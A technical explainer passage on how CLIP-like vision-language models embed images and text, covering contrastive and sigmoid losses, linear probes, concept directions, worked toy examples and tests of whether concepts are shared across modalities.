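# Linear probes and concept directions in vision-language models: testing whether images and text share concepts

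## How CLIP-like models place images and text in one space

A vision-language model is a neural network, or a pair of networks, that handles both images and text. One widely used kind is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). These models have two separate encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and training adjusts both encoders so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" become two points in the same space.

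The training objective of a CLIP-like model does not guarantee that the model learns a single representation of "dog" for both pictures and words. Researchers test whether it does with linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's embedding vectors, and with concept directions, which are vectors along which embeddings change as a concept appears or disappears.

### Two encoders and one similarity score

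The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer that reads word fragments. The two share no weights, and their internal features can have different numbers of dimensions. To put both in one space, the model multiplies the image features by one matrix and the text features by another, which gives vectors with the same number of dimensions, $d$ (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026, *IsoCLIP*). In OpenAI's vision-transformer models, $d$ is 512 or 768. The model then divides each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The result is the embedding, written here as $x$ for an image and $y$ for a text.

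Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close two embeddings are. For vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product:

$$\cos(x,y) = x \cdot y = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_dy_d$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, because each vector is first divided by its length. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), and its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.6.

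### The contrastive loss

Each training step takes a batch of $n$ image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, $n^2$ numbers in all. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

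The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The number $t$ is a scale that the model learns along with its other parameters, and its inverse is called the temperature. When $t$ is large, small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability.

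Take a batch of three pairs with invented similarities and $t = 10$:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "red apples in a bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the car | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Photo of the apples | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

For the photo of the apples, multiplying the similarities by 10 gives 0.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The exponentials of these are 1.65, 7.39 and 12.18, which add up to 21.22. The right caption gets a probability of 12.18 / 21.22 = 0.574, so the loss for this row is −log 0.574 = 0.555. The right captions for the dog and car photos get probabilities of 0.821 and 0.665, with losses of 0.197 and 0.408, so the average loss over the three rows is 0.386. In the columns, which compare each caption with all three photos, the matching photos get probabilities of 0.859, 0.547 and 0.665, and the average loss is 0.388. The loss for the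 whole batch is the mean of the two averages, 0.387. A model that gave all nine pairs the same similarity would have a loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

The same probabilities determine how strongly each caption moves the apple photo's embedding in the next update. Its own caption pulls it closer with a weight of 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. The car caption pushes it away with a weight of 0.348 and the dog caption with a weight of only 0.078, because the loss gives more weight to wrong captions that are more similar to the photo. The car and the apples are both red, so redness helps the model distinguish the apples from the dog but not from the car. Training produces a consistent representation of "red" only to the extent that it helps separate the pairs in a batch.

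*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) points out that contrastive training assumes a caption is unrelated to every image except its own. This makes the training signal somewhat noisy. If a batch contains two dog photos, the loss pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even if that caption describes both accurately. CLIP was trained with 32,768 pairs in a batch, so this must happen very often for common subjects.

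Zhai and colleagues also proposed a different loss, which gives the SigLIP models their name. It treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question, namely whether this image and this caption belong together:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned bias. Mismatches vastly outnumber matches, so Zhai and colleagues start $b$ at −10 and $t$ at 10, which makes the model predict "no match" by default at the start of training. In the toy batch, the dog photo and its caption would start with a score of 3 − 10 = −7 and a loss of about 7, while every mismatched cell would start with a loss close to zero. Training then has to raise the scores of the matches. Each cell's loss depends only on its own score, whereas in CLIP's loss the probabilities of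 all the captions in a row sum to 1, so raising one caption's score lowers the probabilities of the others.

### What the loss leaves out

Every term in both formulas multiplies an image embedding by a text embedding, so the loss uses only the nine numbers in the table. It does not use the similarity between the photo of the car and the photo of the apples, or the similarity between their captions.

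Magistri and colleagues confirm this from the gradient, which determines how training moves each vector. The gradient for an image consists of a pull from the text embeddings and a term that involves only the image itself and keeps its length fixed, so no image attracts or repels another. Training therefore never directly optimises the similarities between images, which people rely on when they use CLIP to compare two pictures. Magistri and colleagues give this as the reason for CLIP's weaker performance in searches for similar images.

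Training constrains image-image similarities only indirectly, so any tidy arrangement of images among themselves is a by-product. Two dog photos that must both lie near captions about dogs will tend to lie near each other, but this constraint is loose. In a 512-dimensional space, for example, three captions span at most three dimensions, and the part of each photo's embedding that lies in the other 509 can rotate freely without changing any image-caption similarity in the table. Hundreds of millions of captions leave much less of this freedom.

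The training loss never compares the difference between dog photos and cat photos with the difference between the words "dog" and "cat", which matters for tests of shared concepts. The first difference is a relation among images and the second is a relation among texts, and the loss depends on each only through similarities between an image and a text.

### Zero-shot classification and retrieval

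A trained CLIP-like model can sort images into classes without further training. The user writes a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose prompt has the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled images. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, in which the user writes several prompts per class, averages their embeddings, and rescales the average to length 1 to get a class vector $c_j$. The user then chooses the class with the largest $x \cdot c_j$, where $x$ is the image embedding. For SigLIP models, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically convert the scores into probabilities over the candidate classes, even though training treated each image-text pair separately. The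 scale and bias are the same for every class, so the class with the highest cosine similarity also gets the highest probability.

In image-text retrieval, the model uses the same similarity score to rank a collection of captions for a given image, or a collection of images for a given caption. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the correct item ranks first, and Recall@5 is the share for which it ranks in the top five. In the toy batch, Recall@1 is 100% in both directions. If the similarity between the photo of the apples and "a red car" rose from 0.20 to 0.26, that photo would retrieve the wrong caption and the car caption would retrieve the wrong photo. This small change would lower Recall@1 to two out of three in both directions, because both measures depend only on the order of the similarities.

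Zero-shot classification also has a second reading, and much of the later argument rests on it. The score $x \cdot c_j$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, with the numbers in the prompt embedding as weights. That is exactly the form of a linear classifier. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, accordingly treat prompts as linear probes whose weights come from the text encoder. With two classes, the rule "choose dog" amounts to

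$$(c_{\text{dog}} - c_{\text{cat}})\cdot x > 0$$

so a difference between two pieces of text draws a flat boundary through the space of images. Whoever wrote the prompts fitted nothing to pictures of dogs or cats.

### Linear probes

A linear probe has the same form, but a researcher learns its weights from labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for linear classifiers that they trained on a network's internal features while leaving the network itself untouched. They compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading at some point without altering the thing measured. For a single concept, the probe turns an embedding into a probability:

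$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. Training minimises the logistic loss, $-\ell\log p-(1-\ell)\log(1-p)$, averaged over the examples, where the label $\ell$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $p$ is the predicted probability that it is present. If $w \cdot x + b = 2$, then $p = 0.88$. The loss is 0.13 if the concept is present and 2.13 if it is absent, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

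A successful probe shows that a concept is linearly accessible in a model's layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each to predict the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, so the error fell because they arrange that information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

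### Concept directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers in this field use "concept" broadly. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) counts any interpretable, high-level property as a concept, such as "wearing a hat", "being a taxi" or "being yellow". A concept direction is a vector along which embeddings differ according to whether the concept is present. One common estimate is the average embedding of examples with the concept minus the average of examples without it. Another is the weight vector of a probe, which can differ from the first estimate.

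*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) gives a stricter definition. A concept has a direction $v$ if, for every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept, such as the same kitchen clean and dirty, the difference between the two embeddings is a multiple of $v$. A probe can separate clean from dirty even when no such direction exists. For example, a clean kitchen might have the embedding (−0.5, −2.5) and a clean carpet (−0.5, 2.5). If making them dirty changes these embeddings by (1, 5) and (1, −5) respectively, a probe that uses only the first coordinate separates clean from dirty perfectly, but the two changes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92.

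The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers every concept a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within it, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The result can depend on how the concept is defined. Probes on a network trained on records of Othello games could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis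 Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

Even among images, one concept can have several directions. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision encoders on the step from "two" to "three" in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within a single kind of image, they found a direction that performed better than chance in every case. A direction found in one kind of image worked on another in only 46.9% of cases, though CLIP-like models did better than image classifiers trained on labels. Researchers should therefore check that a concept has a single image direction before comparing it with the text direction.

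Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the "modality gap" in *Mind the Gap*. Matching still works because an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, but the gap can distort a comparison of probes or directions.

### The model families

Most studies of shared concepts draw on a handful of model families. They differ mainly in their loss and in their training data.

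OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and has never released the data. Cherti and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, to train models with CLIP's architectures and loss on LAION, a public collection, so researchers can look up what the captions contained. OpenAI's models improved faster with scale at zero-shot classification, while the OpenCLIP models improved faster at retrieval. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data.

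SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, uses the pairwise loss described above. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added a captioning task, in which a temporary decoder describes the image and locates objects in it. For the last fifth of training, it also added two losses on images alone. One trains the encoder to match the features of a partial view to those of the full image, and the other trains it to fill in features for hidden patches. So only image-text similarities shape the embeddings in CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, but in SigLIP 2 these additional tasks shape them too.

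Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) keeps CLIP's architecture except for the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, and mainly changes the training data. The curators match captions against lists of concepts in 329 languages and limit how often common concepts such as "cat" can appear, so that they don't crowd out rarer ones such as "Taipei 101".

| Family | Loss | Training data |
|---|---|---|
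| CLIP | Softmax contrastive | 400 million private web pairs |
| OpenCLIP | Softmax contrastive | Public sets, including LAION-400M and the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-2B |
| SigLIP | Pairwise sigmoid | WebLI, a private Google set; English, with a multilingual variant |
| SigLIP 2 | Pairwise sigmoid, captioning, two image-only losses | WebLI in 109 languages, with 90% of pairs from English pages |
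| MetaCLIP 2 | Softmax contrastive | Concept-balanced web pairs in 329 languages, 44% English |

A result for one model family may not hold for another. If a concept direction matches across images and text in SigLIP 2 but not in CLIP, the loss, the training data and the extra image training could each explain the difference.

### Why it matters whether concepts are shared

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, normally need a new set of labelled pictures for each concept they look for in a vision model. If images and text share concepts, they can use text instead, which takes little effort to produce. They can name a direction in image space by finding a phrase whose vector points the same way, and check for a concept by typing it.

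Text can also stand in for images when finding and repairing a classifier's faults. Suppose a bird classifier relies on the background and labels any bird over water a waterbird. To expose this with images, a tester needs photographs of land birds over water, which are scarce. With a shared space, the tester can write a description and give the classifier its embedding instead. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) uses this approach to find the groups of images on which a classifier fails and the attributes that influence its predictions, then retrains the classifier on text embeddings to correct it. The method identified known faults on Waterbirds, a dataset built around this problem, and on two other datasets. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) also uses CLIP to look for faults in other vision models through language.

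These methods all use a sentence in place of the photographs it describes, which is reliable only to the extent that text and image embeddings behave alike. If "over water" has a different direction among captions than among photographs, an auditor who works from text may report a fault that the classifier does not have, or miss one that it does.

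## What "the same concept in both modalities" can mean

Papers use "shared concepts" for at least five different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. For example, auditing a classifier with captions requires a probe that transfers between text and images, while naming an image direction with a phrase requires the text and image directions to match.

### Five claims

As before, $x$ and $y$ are the image and text embeddings. The label $c$ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The subscripts $I$ and $T$ mark quantities that come from images and texts, respectively.

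Separate readability means that each modality has some linear probe that predicts the label:

$$\operatorname{sign}(w_I\cdot x+b_I)=c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{sign}(w_T\cdot y+b_T)=c$$

To test it, a researcher trains one probe on images and another on texts, then scores each on new examples from its own modality. The two probes may use unrelated features, so success is weak evidence that images and text share the concept. An image classifier and a language model trained separately could pass this test for the concept "dog".

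Probe transfer requires the image probe to work on texts without retraining:

$$\operatorname{sign}(w_I\cdot y+b_I)=c$$

The reverse test applies the text probe to images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* defines transfer slightly differently, as agreement between a classifier's predictions for an image and for its caption. Measuring agreement requires no labels, but a classifier that answers "dog" to everything would pass, so accuracy on the real labels matters too. Transfer also does not show what the probe detects. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review the same test in neuroscience and give the example of one object that draws more attention than another, whether people see the objects or hear them. A classifier could then distinguish the two objects across the senses by attention alone.

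Direction match compares the two modalities' concept directions, estimated here as differences between means:

$$v_I=\mathbb{E}[x\mid c=1]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid c=-1],\qquad v_T=\mathbb{E}[y\mid c=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid c=-1],\qquad \cos(v_I,v_T)\approx 1$$

The cosine ignores where the two sets of embeddings lie and how widely they spread, and a probe's accuracy depends on both. Researchers also need to compute the two directions by the same method. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that mean differences and probe weights respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose both are (1, 1). Stretching the first axis tenfold turns the mean difference into (10, 1), but the weights must become (0.1, 1) to keep the probe's scores the same, so the cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. A mean difference from images and a probe's weights from texts can therefore disagree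 for reasons unrelated to modality.

Match after mapping is the claim that some linear map $M$ carries the image directions to the text directions for many concepts $k$:

$$M\,v_I^{(k)}\approx v_T^{(k)}$$

Finding such a map for a single concept is trivial, because a rotation can turn any direction into any other. Matching 500 concepts in a 512-dimensional space is also weak evidence, because some linear map will match them all exactly if no image direction is a weighted sum of the others. The map should therefore be fitted on some concepts and tested on others. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, compare a map that fails this test to a lookup table. They trained small adapters to connect a frozen image classifier with a frozen language model, and left out of the training pairs a few concepts that both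 networks had already learned. In a retrieval test, the combined model recognised the omitted concepts 3.8% of the time, against 81.0% when the training pairs included them. Even a map that extends to new concepts is limited evidence about a CLIP-like model, because such a model compares $x$ with $y$ directly and never applies $M$.

Functional role means that the concept's component affects how the model matches images with text. A researcher can remove the component from an image embedding,

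$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the concept direction rescaled to length 1, and check whether the ranking of captions changes more than it does after removing a random direction. The other four claims concern what an observer can find in the embeddings, and this one concerns what the model does with it. Philosophers draw the same line. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding, under which a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform its task. Removal has a weakness of its own: it also damages any other concept that lies partly along the same direction.

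### Three cases in three dimensions

A small example shows how the claims differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, the vectors are not rescaled to length 1. Each probe has zero bias and uses the shortest weight vector that gives a score of exactly $c$ on its training data.

In case A, images lie at $c(1,5,0)$ and texts at $c(1,0,5)$. The first axis carries the concept in both modalities, but each modality also has a stronger axis of its own. The image probe is $(1,5,0)/26$ and the text probe is $(1,0,5)/26$, so their cosine is $1/26$, or about 0.04. The image probe still transfers perfectly to text, because it gives every text a score of $c/26$, which always has the right sign. Most readers would wrongly take a cosine this low as a sign of unrelated directions.

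The margin is very thin, however. The same probe gives images scores of ±1 and texts scores of only ±0.04. Now add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The probe's accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{26}}{\sigma}\right)\text{ on images}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{26}}\right)\text{ on texts},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Accuracy on images stays above 99.99% for all the noise levels below, while accuracy on texts collapses:

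| Noise $\sigma$ | Image probe on texts | Probe on axis 1 alone, either modality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 98% |
| 1 | 58% | 84% |

The last column shows that the shared information was present. The image probe puts most of its weight on axis 2, which works best for images but is useless for texts. Kaplan and colleagues describe the same problem in brain scans, where the measurement points that best separate two objects by sight may not be the ones that sight and touch share. Poor transfer can therefore result from how the researcher trained the probe.

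In case B, images and texts lie on a single axis, images at $c$ and texts at $c-3$. Images with and without the concept are therefore at 1 and −1, and the corresponding texts are at −2 and −4. The image and text concept directions have a cosine of 1. The image probe has its threshold at 0, so it classifies every text as lacking the concept and gets half of a balanced set wrong. Centring, which here means adding 3 to every text, makes transfer perfect. Even without centring, the model can classify images by their dot products with the two texts. An image at 1 has products of −2 with the positive text and −4 with the negative one, and an image at −1 has products of 2 and 4, so each image scores higher with its correct text.

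In case C, images lie at $c(0,1,0)$ and texts at $c(0,0,1)$. Each modality's own probe classifies it perfectly, but the image probe gives every text a score of zero, so it performs at chance on text. A map that swaps axes 2 and 3 would make the directions match exactly.

One quantity explains the pattern. With equally many examples of each label, and noise that does not depend on the label, the image probe gives a centred text an average score of

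$$c\,\frac{v_I\cdot v_T}{v_I\cdot v_I},$$

and image-text pairs with the same label are more similar, on average, than pairs with different labels by $\tfrac{1}{2}\,v_I\cdot v_T$. Both depend on the dot product of the two directions. It is 4 in cases A and B and 0 in case C, so the concept helps the model match images with texts in A and B but has no effect in C.

| | A: one weak common axis | B: same axis, shifted | C: separate axes |
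|---|---|---|---|
| Separate readability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image probe on texts | Perfect without noise | Half right; perfect after centring | Chance |
| Cosine of the directions | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Match after mapping | Yes, swapping axes 2 and 3 | Already matches | Yes, swapping axes 2 and 3 |
| Functional role in matching | Yes, through axis 1 only | Yes | None |

Case A also shows that a concept can be readable mostly along an axis that doesn't affect image-text similarity. Axis 2 accounts for 25/26 of the squared length of the image direction, but removing it from the images changes no image-text similarity, because every text is zero on that axis. Removing axis 1 sets all the similarities to zero.

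Some of these claims imply others. If the image probe works on both images and texts, the concept is linearly readable in both modalities. If the two directions match, they also match after mapping, because the map can be the identity. The reverse implications fail in case C.

Real systems show similar splits. In a study that Kaplan and colleagues review, volunteers either made or watched the hand gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Using activity in a region of the parietal cortex, a classifier could identify the gestures within each condition, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other, as in case C. A later study did find transfer in that region, perhaps because it selected its measurement points better, and this would put the region closer to case A. In CLIP, *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) found that probes can read concepts first from images and then, in later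 layers, from texts, but transfer between the two only in the deepest layers.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures in three vision-language models that generate text. Vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 across modalities, but a rotation fitted on five emotions matched the sixth better than chance in 31 of 36 comparisons. Adding a text-derived vector while a model processed a face shifted its reading of the emotion about as well as adding an image-derived one. In these models, then, direction match is weak, match after mapping holds in part, and vectors from either modality can serve the same function.

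Whether a direction from one modality works in the other can also depend on the concept. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and images. They computed a direction from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and added it to the model's internal state while it generated an image. In the model with the strongest transfer, directions derived from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as those derived from images. Emotion transferred well both from text to images and from images to text, but left versus right failed to transfer in most settings.

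### What makes a label a semantic category

All five tests need only a label that divides the data, and many such labels don't correspond to any category that people would recognise. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read every one of these groupings, including arbitrary ones, from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly.

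Only the odd-even and small-large groupings passed a harder test, in which the classifier had to handle digits it had not been trained on. For example, it might learn to separate odd from even without seeing a 7 or an 8, and then have to classify both. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable "abstract" if it passes this test. They also found that, at one stage of a task in monkeys, a classifier could read the current set of rules from activity in part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on new conditions.

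A claim about "dog" as a semantic category should also cover new instances, new wording and new visual styles. A text probe that only detects the word "dog" will do well on ordinary captions, but it will miss "a sleeping terrier" and respond to "a hot dog with mustard". An image probe that relies on grass and leashes will fail on a sketch of a dog indoors. Held-out data drawn from the same collections of captions and photographs may not reveal either fault. Sonthalia and colleagues found that a direction for "two" or "three" from one kind of image often failed on another, which suggests that the visual side of this test is hard to pass.

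Transfer between modalities does not replace these checks. A probe labelled "dog" could detect outdoor scenes and still transfer well, because captions that mention a park tend to accompany photographs with grass. A stronger design trains the probe on photographs of some breeds and tests it on captions that describe other breeds without using the word "dog". Another approach changes the surface of the inputs but keeps their content. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well a linear map could predict a language model's features from those of a separately trained vision model, and the reverse. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not weaken the match, but removing the foreground objects did. Scrambling the captions' words also weakened it, though only when predicting language from vision. The paper concludes that the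 two kinds of model converge on a "shared semantic code". These results support calling the code semantic, but it is shared only in the sense that the features match after mapping, because the study fitted a new map for every pair of models.

### Strict and lenient readings of "shared"

Under a strict definition, a concept is shared only if the same direction represents it in both modalities. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) adds the assumption that a shared concept has the same average squared activation for images and for texts. That condition can exclude concepts for reasons unrelated to how the model encodes them. For example, sky is visible in many outdoor photographs but people seldom mention it in captions, so this average would differ even if both encoders used the same direction.

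On a lenient reading, what matters is that the concepts stand in the same relations to one another. If dogs are close to cats and far from cars among the images, and the words show the same pattern, the two modalities share a structure even if no direction matches. Formally, with $\mu^{(k)}$ as the average embedding for concept $k$,

$$\cos\!\left(\mu_I^{(k)},\mu_I^{(l)}\right)\approx\cos\!\left(\mu_T^{(k)},\mu_T^{(l)}\right)\quad\text{for all pairs of concepts } k,l.$$

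Psychologists call this second-order isomorphism, which Shepard and Chipman proposed in 1970. Testing for it means comparing the similarities among image vectors with the similarities among text vectors, so it doesn't require comparing an image vector directly with a text vector.

A good reason to accept this criterion is that the axes of a network's internal space are usually arbitrary, and rotating the whole space leaves every distance within it unchanged. Two networks trained separately have no common axes, so comparing their vectors directly would be meaningless. The choice of criterion also depends on what a concept is. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) distinguishes theories that treat concepts as self-contained content, as positions in a web of relations, or as evolving processes. On the relational view, matching similarities are close to what sharing a concept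 means.

People appear to meet the lenient standard. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with 100 captions. The average arrangements for the two modalities had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between individual arrangements was only 0.16, so the match is close only after averaging over many people. Because the similarities among captions predicted activity in visual areas, Simkova and colleagues are also reluctant to conclude that the brain stores meanings in a form independent of the senses.

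For CLIP-like models, the lenient criterion is too weak on its own. Suppose the images of dogs, cats and cars lie on axes 1, 2 and 3, and the words "dog", "cat" and "car" lie on axes 2, 3 and 1. Within each modality every pair of concepts has a cosine of 0, so the similarity structures are identical. But the dog image has a cosine of 1 with "car" and 0 with "dog", and the model labels every image wrongly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the corresponding philosophical objection that, without a further criterion for what a representation is about, matching structure may reflect spurious correlation. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in practice that matching only the overall distributions of two sets of embeddings did not recover which items belonged together, but adding correct pairings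 for as little as 1% of the data was enough.

Similarity structures can also agree for reasons that exist before a model learns any concepts. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that image embeddings partly follow a dictionary's hierarchy of categories before training, while text embeddings acquire it during training.

How well the similarities agree depends on the measure. Gideoni and colleagues found two city photographs with a cosine of 0.96 whose captions had a cosine of 0.44, and two pictures of small birds with a cosine of −0.06 whose captions had a cosine of 0.97. These figures come from separately trained vision and text models, but CLIP did only slightly better. The typical gap between its image-image and caption-caption similarities was 2.9 times the gap between two text models, versus 3.3 times for the separate models.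 This is unsurprising, since CLIP's loss never compares images with images. Part of the gap may be a uniform difference in the level of similarity, which a rank correlation would ignore. Single captions also omit much of what a picture shows. Averaging several captions per image improved the match in work by He and colleagues, so averages over many examples of a concept are a fairer basis for comparison.

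*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point by ordering such criteria from weak to strong. Two models can give every item the same nearest neighbours but different distances, for example if one compresses large distances more than the other. Comparing ten nearest neighbours is also a much finer test among 100,000 images than among 1,000. A claim of common structure therefore needs to specify the relation compared, the error allowed, the number of items and how the embeddings were processed.

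The stricter claims still matter when someone wants to use a text embedding directly in place of an image embedding in a model with a common space. Common similarity structure, the sixth claim in the table, is more useful as a reason to try fitting a map between the modalities.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readability | Train a probe in each modality and test it on new examples from that modality | Either probe does no better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones |
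| Probe transfer | Apply each probe unchanged to the other modality, before and after centring | Accuracy stays near chance after centring, although each modality's own probe succeeds |
| Direction match | Compute the cosine between the image and text mean differences | The "dog" directions match no better than "dog" in images and "car" in texts |
| Match after mapping | Fit a linear map on some concepts and test it on others | Held-out concepts match no better than under a map fitted to shuffled pairs |
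| Functional role | Remove the concept's component and rank the captions again | Rankings change no more than after removing a random direction |
| Common similarity structure | Correlate the similarities among concepts in images with those in texts | The correlation is no higher than after shuffling the concept names in one modality |

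## Training concept probes and checking them within one modality

Every cross-modal test starts with a probe or direction fitted in one modality. If an image probe labelled "dog" has learned to detect grass instead, its accuracy on captions is poor evidence about the concept of a dog. Checks within each modality therefore come before any comparison between the two.

### Building the image and text sets

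What a probe learns depends on its negatives, the examples without the concept. A dog probe trained with photographs of cats as negatives learns whatever separates dogs from cats. With random photographs as negatives, it can also rely on grass, leashes and outdoor light, since these separate the classes too. The image and text sets need the same kind of negatives, because a "dog versus cat" direction from photographs and a "dog versus car" direction from captions could differ even in a model that represents dogs identically in both modalities.

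Ideally, positives and negatives differ only in the concept. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator to build such sets, for example by rendering the same street with and without a pedestrian, or with the pedestrian facing left and then right. The paper studies models that generate text, but the design also suits CLIP-like models. With real photographs, researchers can only approximate this design by matching positives and negatives on scene, lighting and style. Each image also needs a caption that mentions the concept whenever the image shows it, so that the label means the same thing in both modalities.

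Matching is never perfect, so it helps to know how correlated concepts can be before probes become less accurate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then increased the correlation between pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, in the training data. Probes on two language models recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond it. Mueller and colleagues also confirmed that each probe performed at chance on the concepts it was not trained to detect. The same check works for images. On a test set in which dogs are equally common indoors and outdoors, a "dog" probe should do no better than chance at predicting which photographs were taken outdoors.

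The training and test sets should share no instances. For example, ten photographs of one dog should all go in the same set, as should all the captions of one photograph. Theodoridis and colleagues split their data by location, using eight of the simulator's maps for training, one for validation and another for testing. For an attribute such as "red", each attribute-object pair should appear in only one set. A probe trained on red cars and tested on other red cars could succeed by recognising red cars as a unit, so it is better to test it on red cups, with blue cups as negatives. For the same reason, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) uses separate probes for single concepts and for whole objects.

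### Fitting the probe

In a CLIP-like model, the final embedding is the natural layer for cross-modal tests because it is the only layer where images and texts share a space. Probes on earlier layers show where in an encoder a concept first becomes detectable.

Earlier layers have one vector for each patch of the image, and researchers must combine these before they can train a simple probe. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged them, which discards the layout of the patches, so a probe could fail on the averaged vectors even if the layer contains the concept. A pedestrian's orientation, for example, might still be recoverable from how the patches are arranged, so they also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two results.

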